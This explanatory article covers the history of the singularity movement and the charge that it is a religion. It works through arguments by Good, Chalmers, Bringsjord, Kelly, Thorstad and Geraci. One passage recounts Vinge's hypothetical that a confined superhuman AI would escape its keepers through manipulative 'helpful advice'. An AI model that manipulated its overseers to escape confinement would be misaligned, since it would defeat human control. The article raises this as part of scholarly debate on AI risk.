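# Trust in AI developers to manage superhuman systems, and the charge that the singularity movement is a religion

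## What the singularity movement is and what is disputed

The technological singularity is a predicted turning point when machines become far more intelligent than humans. People who write about it usually say that little can be known about life afterwards. The singularity movement is the loose set of people and organisations who expect this turning point and work to bring it about or to make it go well. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and members of a few internet mailing lists started the movement. Since about 2010, some of their readers have founded companies that now build the most capable AI models.

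Critics have long said that the singularity movement is faith presented as science. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". Many people assume that whoever builds superhuman AI will foresee the dangers and deal with them, and their opponents call this faith too.

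### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at about human level or above across most intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every living player is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence means an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that a machine might be superintelligent within a single domain, but he limited his argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to general superintelligence. The dispute over whether the singularity movement is a religion also concerns the general kind.

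An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, ever faster. The singularity is the event this loop would produce. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, used both terms for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The two are worth distinguishing because superintelligence could arrive after decades of ordinary human research, without an explosion. A self-improvement loop could also start and then stall, if each step required more effort than the previous one had saved.

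Friendly AI is the older name for superhuman AI designed to benefit humans and not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the term. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied it to any AI system at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Alignment, the current name for much of the same work, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

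"Aligned" and "friendly" overlap in meaning but are not equivalent. An aligned system follows somebody's intentions, so one perfectly aligned with a murderer would help with the murder. A developer who promises an aligned superintelligence is therefore promising less than the friendly system Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, which ideally would do the friendly thing even if every one of its programmers was wrong about what that was.

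### From Good's paper to the frontier developers

Alan Turing had the outline of the idea in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's remark that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The argument that the movement still uses came from the British statistician I. J. Good. He had a version of it by 1959, and Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most later writers date to 1965, gave it its lasting form. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than humans could, its successor could do the same again,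 and human intelligence would fall far behind. (The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in formal premises.)

Good opened the paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He added that the machine would be the last invention that humans need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky and others later devoted much of their writing to what would make a machine docile, and whether anything could. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

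Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". John von Neumann had used it in conversation in the 1950s to describe accelerating progress in general. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first in print on the subject. He presented his main statement, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the brain.

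Vinge's confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought prevention was hopeless, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first.

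The movement formed online. The Extropians, a group enthusiastic about life extension and the technological enhancement of humans, ran a mailing list on which Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and a young Yudkowsky debated the singularity in September 1998. A selection of fifteen posts from that debate survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), and the first discusses whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

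Two years later Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to speed up the singularity, but within months he began to doubt that high intelligence brings benevolence, and he turned to designing benevolence into AI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced the resulting 740-kilobyte document to a mailing list in April. The version that the institute launched that June ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, since a machine that kept improving would outgrow such safeguards. Yudkowsky marked both regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) with a minus sign in the policy chapter.

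A short introduction to the theory, *What is Friendly AI?*, appeared in 2001 on the website of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to bring the singularity to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, dates he repeated in 2024. Adherents were called singularitarians, though they disagreed about what the term meant. In 2000 Yudkowsky had applied it to people who work towards the singularity, which he described as a secular and non-mystical event. Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", wording that critics of the movement might also use.

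Some readers of this literature went into business. Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, according to the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*, and Google later bought the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a February 2023 post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman meant the post partly as a jab, since he began by crediting Yudkowsky, who regards the race to AGI as a catastrophe, with doing more than anyone to speed it up. Even so, the post and Legg's career are both evidence of the movement's influence.

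Distrust among the founders led to new companies. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its account of the rivalry at Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015, which Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, attended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI because they feared that Hassabis would use AGI to make himself a dictator. He says some of their colleagues later left to form Anthropic. Windows Central reports his account, which is second-hand because he joined OpenAI years after its founding.

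The heads of these companies now talk about the singularity in the present tense. In June 2025 Altman described scientists' growing productivity with AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) reported that he also acknowledged this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. Hassabis has said humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), several of their peers were announcing by August 2026 that humanity had reached the threshold.

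The term "singularity" has come to mean something weaker than it did for Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence essential to it. Axios defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. An executive can truthfully report that AI models speed up AI research even when no superintelligence exists, and executives have an incentive to do so because they want to impress investors.

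### Five beliefs

When somebody calls all this faith, it is often unclear which belief they mean. The word has served against at least five:

- Superhuman AI will come.
- It will come soon.
- It will be friendly to humans, or people can make it so.
- It will probably destroy us.
- Its developers will manage it.

A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, except that anyone who expects superhuman AI soon must also expect it to arrive at some point. Bostrom reported in 2003 that several authors saw a substantial chance of superintelligence within a few decades, and added that it might take much longer. The beliefs about friendliness, destruction and management can also be conditional. A person who doubts that anyone will ever build a superintelligence may still think that it would kill everyone if somebody did.

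Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, all expect machines to surpass humans eventually, but they disagree widely about how this will happen and whether it will go well. Kurzweil gives dates and expects a good outcome, chiefly because he thinks humans will merge with their machines, so his optimism does not depend much on careful developers. Yudkowsky thinks AI will most likely kill everyone, and TIME reports that he has given such warnings for more than two decades. He also wrote a near-book-length design for a friendly machine, which is consistent with his warnings because he can believe that people could make AI friendly without believing that the people now building it will. LeCun denies that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence, considers talk of extinction absurd, and trusts engineers to build in safeguards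 as they go. His trust in engineers is separate from his technical views, so a run of safety failures at the leading companies would weaken the case for it, but evidence that AGI is near would not.

The beliefs about friendliness and management are the easiest pair to confuse. Friendliness is a property of the machine, while management is what people and institutions do when they test a machine, notice hazards, hold a product back or switch it off. Either could exist without the other. Vinge recounts that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed keeping superhuman machines inside rules or physical confinement and examining their results before using them. This would be management that doesn't require a friendly machine. Vinge thought it would fail. He argued that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally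 set it free. He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour less restricted models. Drexler's proposal works only if the keepers can stay ahead of the machine and can be slower than their rivals without losing out to them.

### Three forms of the religion critique

Critics who call the singularity movement a religion make several different complaints. One is that believers hold their view with little or no evidence, and perhaps think they ought to, an attitude philosophers call fideism. Testing this complaint requires examining the arguments and data, because a forecast's truth doesn't depend on how careful its supporters are. It also matters how people hold the belief. According to Gizmodo, Good disbelieved in God but still gave God's existence a small positive probability so that new data could change his mind.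 Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong, with hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s and no machine ever "waking up". In 2007 he gave a talk entitled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" Neither man was a fideist, though two examples can't show how a whole movement reasons.

Another complaint is that the singularity resembles a religious apocalypse. Predictions of it include the end of the present age, a possible escape from death and a being of godlike power, and many readers have noticed the parallels. Vinge himself imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods". A critic must show that the likeness is closer than one would find between any two stories about a drastic future, and then that it gives a reason for doubt. An astronomer's warning about an asteroid resembles a prophecy of fire from the sky, but that alone is no reason to doubt the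 warning. Resemblance counts against a belief only with a further claim, for instance that people hold the belief because it satisfies an old longing and would hold it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

The remaining complaint is that the movement behaves like a church or a sect, with founders, revered texts, converts, donors and schisms. This can be tested only by observing how its members act and comparing them with people in political parties, scientific schools and start-up companies, which have most of those features too. Even if the complaint proved correct, that would not settle whether superhuman AI is coming. It would, however, affect how much the members' agreement counts as evidence. If a community attracts people who already believe and drives out those who stop, agreement among its members is much weaker evidence than agreement among the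 same number of independent witnesses.

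## The charge that belief in the singularity lacks evidence

In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, and two co-authors tried to prove that people who believe in the singularity are fideists. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello) concludes that people who expect the singularity lack adequate grounds, whether or not it happens. The three accept that fideism has had serious defenders in religion, such as Kierkegaard, but doubt that it deserves a hearing in science and engineering.

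### How the authors grade belief

The argument starts from a class of events that the authors call weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if learning of it would greatly change rational people's beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can observe yet, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Their main examples are the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection. They put the singularity, which they define as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than humans, in the same class. They add that this doesn't make it supernatural. Belief in an event of this class doesn't have to rest on faith. A pandemic caused by a virus that has not evolved yet would also meet all three criteria, and epidemiologists who warn of one are not relying on faith.

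To grade the grounds for a belief, the authors borrow a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Its midpoint is "counterbalanced", the grade of a proposition that a rational person would bet neither for nor against. Four grades lie below it, down to "certainly false", and four lie above:

- Probable: somewhat better supported than its denial.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: roughly the standard for a murder conviction in the United States.
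- Evident: what healthy senses report, for example that there is a cup on the desk.
- Certain: truths of logic such as 1 = 1, and facts about one's own mind such as "I exist".

They then define three views about what it takes to believe in a weighty, unseen and temporally removed event:

- Rationalism: the believer must have a formally valid deductive argument whose premises are each at least probable. Strong rationalists, among whom the authors count themselves, want premises that are certain.
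- Empiricism: the believer must have perceived the being or event directly, with normal senses, and may then reason validly from there.
- Fideism: one ought to believe despite having little or no evidence, which means that every argument for the belief has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

In an earlier version, the 2011 extended abstract *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord defined a fideist more narrowly, as someone who thinks people ought to believe with no evidence at all, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary. The 2012 definition also includes a person who has a good deal of evidence, if one premise in each of their arguments is no more likely to be true than false.

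### The Good–Chalmers argument

The authors apply this framework to what they regard as the main serious case for the singularity, Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it in steps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

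1. AI will arrive.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow.
3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will arrive.

Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Every premise also assumed that there would be no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

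Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and only beings on a planet where it had evolved could notice that it had.

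The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people produce the AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

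The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers also considered gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, in which case the total increase never exceeds about 21%. He considered diminishing returns a serious obstacle but thought it more likely that someone would choose to stop the process.

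### The proof by cases

Bringsjord and his co-authors drop Chalmers's time limits and defeaters and ask which of the positive grades his premises deserve. They focus on the arrival of human-level AI.

They describe a world in which human-level AI never arrives, to show that its arrival is not certain. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, and mathematicians have defined imaginary machines that can compute things no Turing machine can. Suppose that human minds are machines of this stronger kind, while AI systems and the process of building them stay within a Turing machine's limits. AI could then never reach the human level. This scenario contains no contradiction, so the arrival of human-level AI is not a truth of logic or mathematics.

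That is correct, but the same goes for every claim about the future. One can also describe without contradiction a world in which the sun does not rise tomorrow. The authors therefore need the story to show more than logical possibility. They say that nobody has refuted beyond reasonable doubt the view that minds can do more than Turing machines, so the arrival of human-level AI is not beyond reasonable doubt either.

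In one of two replies printed after the chapter, the writer Michael Anissimov objects that decades of cognitive science support treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He suspects that the authors share an old intuition that humans are special, which has been wrong before, for instance about whether humans are animals. Anissimov overlooks that, when arguing about certainty, the authors merely suppose that minds exceed Turing machines. His objection is stronger against their argument about reasonable doubt, because a doubt is reasonable only if there is some reason to hold it.

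Bringsjord had made a related argument in a separate commentary on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers replied in a second paper, *The Singularity*, that he saw little reason to think that minds exceed Turing machines. If they do, he added, engineers might build the natural processes responsible into an artificial system. If they don't, intelligence still varies enormously among ordinary computing systems, from mice to Einstein, and there is no reason to think that humans are near the top. Human-level AI and superintelligence therefore remain possible on either view of the mind.

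The authors also argue that the arrival of human-level AI is not evident, because nobody perceives anything that points to it. They note that machines in 2012 could not converse as well as a sharp toddler or write simple programs from a mathematical definition.

That leaves the word "probable". The authors say that research on mechanical reasoning goes back to Aristotle and, when they wrote, still had not produced even a mediocre novice programmer. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument" and offer another. People who say that AI+ will probably surpass human intelligence must know how the two differ, they argue, and they found no account of that difference in the literature. Faster hardware would not be enough. They would not consider visiting aliens ultraintelligent for playing perfect chess by running an algorithm that humans already know on better hardware.

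Vinge, who wrote the other printed reply, agreed that the software of 2012 would be an absurd candidate for superintelligence at any speed. He proposed a different comparison, with a machine that passes Turing's test (by passing for a human in written conversation) and is then run much faster. Vinge had called this "weak superhumanity" in 1993, and it is as specific a goal as Turing's test. Chalmers similarly imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years. The authors' demand is also too strict in general. People can tell that one novelist is better than another, and expect that somebody will one day surpass both, without a theory of literary talent.

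### Whether forecasters can avoid fideism

The authors rule out rationalism and empiricism, and infer that believers must be fideists. Their definition of empiricism excludes all forecasts, because nobody can perceive an event that has not happened. In June 1945, a physicist who expected the first atomic bomb test to succeed could not have been an empiricist in this sense, because nobody had seen an atomic bomb explode. The authors apply a looser standard to past events, since they describe some arguments for the Resurrection as empiricist although nobody now alive witnessed it.

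The physicist would still have escaped fideism, because he could have argued validly from premises about nuclear fission that were each at least probable, which is all that the authors' weak form of rationalism requires. Their framework therefore doesn't make every forecast of an unprecedented event an act of faith. But a forecaster's only defence is to show that the premises are probable, and the authors admit that their historical argument against this is thin.

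Failing the tests is also not enough to make someone a fideist. The authors' definition requires every argument for the belief to have a weak premise, but they examine only one argument and do not discuss Chalmers's reasons for its premises. Fideism is also a view about what people ought to believe, as a commenter called Normal_Anomaly pointed out on the forum LessWrong, under a post by jfm (2011), *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. Most of the believers there thought that they needed evidence and had it, and being mistaken about the evidence would not make them fideists.

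Vinge did not try to supply the missing proof. He thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics, and that careful experiments on future technology were rarely possible. He advised planners to prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that show which one is coming true. He didn't mind some fideism, or reliance on faith, in entrepreneurs, since without it many inventions would be lost or delayed. His method suits planners who have to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't estimate how probable any scenario is. It works only if people name the benchmarks in advance and revise their views according to whether machines reach them.

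### How probable the conclusion is

Suppose a believer gives human-level AI a probability of 0.8, AI+ a probability of 0.7 if AI arrives, and AI++ a probability of 0.7 if AI+ arrives. The probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. Bringsjord and his co-authors instead use a weakest-link principle, on which an argument is as strong as its weakest part. The weakest premise here has a probability of 0.7, so the conclusion counts as "probable", even though it is more likely false than true.

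The principle can also rank two believers in the wrong order. Under it, a person whose premises have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 is a fideist, because one premise is only counterbalanced, while a person with three premises at 0.7 is a rationalist. Yet the fideist's conclusion has a probability of 0.45 and the rationalist's only 0.34. Three equally strong premises would each need a probability of about 0.79 for the conclusion to reach even odds, and about 0.98 for it to reach 95%.

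A probability of 0.39 does not warrant belief. Somebody who accepts these numbers should say that superintelligence will probably not arrive by this route. But they may still have good reason to prepare, just as people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 39%. How much preparation is reasonable depends on the stakes and the cost. The authors set this question aside in a footnote that mentions Pascal's Wager. Chalmers thought that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. Someone can prepare for that reason without believing that the singularity will come.

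### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of WIRED, made a similar charge to a wider audience. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions he found behind the fear of a superhuman AI takeover and answered each with a claim he thought had more evidence.

| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| AI is already growing smarter exponentially. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. |
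| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own. | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either. |
| Silicon can support human intelligence. | The cost of copying human thought in another material will limit it. |
| Intelligence can grow without limit. | No dimension of intelligence is infinite. |
| A superintelligence could solve most problems. | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires. |

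Kelly called the expectation "more akin to a religious belief" because the assumptions lack evidence. But a lack of evidence alone doesn't make a belief religious. Investors often make forecasts without evidence, and people usually call these speculation.

Some of the assumptions also go further than the singularity argument requires. The argument needs intelligence to grow well past the human level, but not without limit. Kelly asked why humans could not already be at the maximum, but he gave no evidence that they are, and Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the limit. AI doesn't have to think like a human either. Chalmers measured intelligence by what a system does, so a machine that thought in an alien way but achieved superhuman results would still count as more intelligent than humans.

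Kelly's best-known point is that nobody can rank minds on a single scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of acorns, which no human can do, yet nobody calls squirrels superhuman. But a machine that outperformed people in every dimension would surpass them even without a common scale. Kelly replied that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as specialised tools. This may be true, but the machine only has to beat humans, who are generalists too. Chalmers had also shown how to run his argument without the word "intelligence". The argument then requires a capacity that helps its owner create systems with more of it, such as programming ability, and it requires other abilities that people care about to increase along with that capacity.

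Kelly's objection to what he called "thinkism" is more damaging. Cells grow at their own pace however clever the researcher is, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This casts doubt on forecasts that a superintelligence would cure ageing within days. The objection is weaker against forecasts that AI systems will rapidly improve software, because software experiments run on computers, but training a large model also takes time and a lot of hardware.

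### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes believers' expectation that self-improving systems will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so most writers on the intelligence explosion assume faster growth. Thorstad cites a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which intelligence approaches infinity after eighteen months.

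He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, partly because growth that looks explosive often levels off. In 1960, a famous model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion.

Good ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it will remain even if AI systems do the research.

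Another of his reasons is that a single bottleneck can limit overall progress. If nine-tenths of a computation's running time shrinks to nothing and the last tenth stays the same, the whole computation becomes only ten times faster. Likewise, AI systems that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research instantly could speed it up at most tenfold as long as humans or slow experiments supplied the rest. Physical limits cause further delays, since new hardware requires mines, factories and electricity, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

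Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. He invites believers to name a measure that shows exponential improvement and says none has provided a plausible one.

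This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially. Another possible scale is the length of task that a system can complete, measured in hours of human work. If those hours doubled at a steady rate, that would be exponential growth. Chalmers had warned that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

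The same difficulty affects the dispute with Bostrom, whose formula sets the speed of intelligence growth equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose AI does the designing, so effort rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and only linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

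Bostrom cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as evidence of falling recalcitrance. He assumed that the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that a doubling took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But 43 years of such doublings multiply the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort per additional transistor fell steeply even though the effort per doubling rose. Moore's law therefore supports Thorstad only if a unit of intelligence corresponds to a doubling of hardware, which he tries to show with examples from chess and weather prediction.

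Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers does not have this problem. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was Alan Turing. Chalmers suggested that Turing's design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet they produced the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and is weak evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability need not rise together.

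Thorstad allows that research may still go modestly beyond present knowledge despite diminishing returns. A more recent paper, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes up this possibility. It accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI models' capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

### Which premises have gained support

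Bringsjord and his co-authors named a milestone that others could check. They wrote that no machine could take the mathematical definition of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers and return a program that computes it, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes.

If this task is taken literally, no computer will ever be able to do it for every function. For any program, we can define a function that always equals 1 if the program eventually stops and always equals 0 if it runs forever. Either way the function is constant, so a trivial program computes it. But a machine that always found the right trivial program could determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do that. As far as anyone knows, human programmers can't do it either, so failing at this task doesn't show that AI falls short of humans.

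The classroom version is a fair test, and Vinge guessed at the time that the computers of 2012 could already pass it. Language models now routinely do so, writing a working program from the definition of the greatest common divisor. They also converse far better than any toddler, and the best can pass for a person in a short written conversation. Turing had predicted that computers would do this by about 2000. The authors said that his prediction had fallen "completely flat", but it came true about 25 years late.

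The premise that human-level AI will arrive therefore now has much more support. The authors treated poor conversation and poor programming as evidence against it, so they should treat success at both as evidence for it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a brief conversation and a classroom exercise test only a small part of what people can do. Still, Vinge had complained that people call milestones trivial once machines reach them, and the authors did so before machines had reached one. They expected computers to coordinate every vehicle on the planet soon and called the core of the task "rather trivial".

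The step from AI to AI+ has gained some support too. Chalmers could not say in 2010 which method would lead to human-level AI. The leading systems now come from machine learning, which he classed as extendible, and developers have extended it many times by enlarging the models and the data. But Thorstad notes that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it. If the exponent were 0.05, halving the error would take about a million times as much computing. So an extendible method can become too expensive to extend long before it reaches a natural limit.

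The step from AI+ to AI++ has gained the least evidence. Developers use AI models to write code for newer models, so programming ability feeds back into AI development, as Chalmers suggested it might. But code is only one part of AI research, and writing it faster helps little if experiments still have to wait for computing power. A good test of the proportionality thesis would hold computing power and human effort fixed and measure how much each new generation of AI speeds up research. Even a large gain in one generation would not answer Thorstad's question about the hundredth.

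## The likeness between singularity forecasts and religious prophecy

Many people distrust singularity forecasts because the forecasts promise much of what religions promise. Vinge noted the similarity in the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the approaching year 2000 coincided with what he considered objective evidence of a singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter by the science writer Adam Becker, quotes the passage.

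MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds", often repeated as "the rapture of the nerds", turns the similarity into an accusation. Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift living believers into heaven and leave everybody else to face years of disaster. The phrase implies that programmers have invented an escape from death that needs no God. The comparison is loose, because the Rapture saves only the faithful. By contrast, when Kurzweil was asked at a festival in 2024 whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years, he answered "Absolutely", and the only condition he mentioned was being alive in five years.

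### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, gave that name to a set of hopes he found in popular science books, above all those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. An apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text that reveals God's hidden plan. Jewish and Christian authors wrote the ones Geraci has in mind between the second century BCE and the first century CE. He finds four main features in them:

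- A divided world: good is at war with evil, and believers feel alienated because evil seems to be winning.
- A coming transformation: God will soon intervene, and nothing can prevent it.
- New bodies: sinful human bodies cannot enter God's kingdom, so believers receive glorified ones.
- A perfected realm: the new world contains no evil and no death.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) matches each feature to the books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men divide the world into mind and body, and blame the body for slow learning, forgetting and death. Evolution takes God's role, since they present superhuman machines as its inevitable result. They predict that people will then copy their minds from the brain into a machine ("uploading") and live in a virtual paradise. Computers will bring back the dead by simulating them. Eventually, intelligent machines will spread through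 the universe and turn it into one enormous thinking computer.

The apostle Paul's description of the resurrection in 1 Corinthians 15:50–54 closely matches a short passage from Kurzweil's 2006 article *Reinventing humanity*.

| Feature | Paul | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Divided world | Perishable flesh and blood, against what is imperishable | "Frail bodies with all their limitations", against life free of those limits |
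| Coming transformation | A change in the twinkling of an eye, at the last trumpet | A sudden explosion in machine intelligence and a merger of humans with machines |
| New bodies | The dead rise and the living change, and both become imperishable | People transcend their bodies and live as long as they choose |
| Perfected realm | The kingdom of God, with death defeated | A world without illness, hunger, poverty or pollution |

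Even the wording can be similar. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye", and Paul wrote that believers would be changed "in the twinkling of an eye". But Paul expected the change to come from God, who he believed could not fail, while the change Kurzweil predicts depends on fallible engineers. Kurzweil also does not divide people into the saved and the damned.

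Forecasts by writers other than these two resemble religious prophecy less closely. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects humans to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on new bodies or an afterlife. Moravec himself also warned that superintelligence is not perfection.

Parts of the pattern also appear in secular forecasts. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. It promised that a great change was near, that human bodies would be free of an ancient disease, and that the world would be permanently better. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

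### Scholars who describe and critics who dismiss

Geraci calls these forecasts "religious" but doesn't conclude that they are false. He says the promises matter to public life whether or not they are plausible, and that many experts find them plausible. He also defends the forecasters' honesty, since Kurzweil openly called his work a spiritual quest and wrote of the need for a new religion. Geraci worries that religious hopes influence which research gets money, and he wants people to debate those hopes openly. Geraci and Robinson (2019) write in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that scientists who promise immortal uploaded minds are doing "religious work" and competing with other religions.

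Geraci compares the United States with Japan to show that culture shapes these visions. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when Japanese factories introduced early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Neither example involves a final transformation or an escape from the body. The examples are good evidence that religion influences how people welcome machines, but weaker evidence about forecasts, because a priest who blesses a factory robot is not predicting when machines will surpass humans.

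Ali argues in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* that Geraci studies religion without considering its connection to race, and so misses part of what drives talk of an AI apocalypse.

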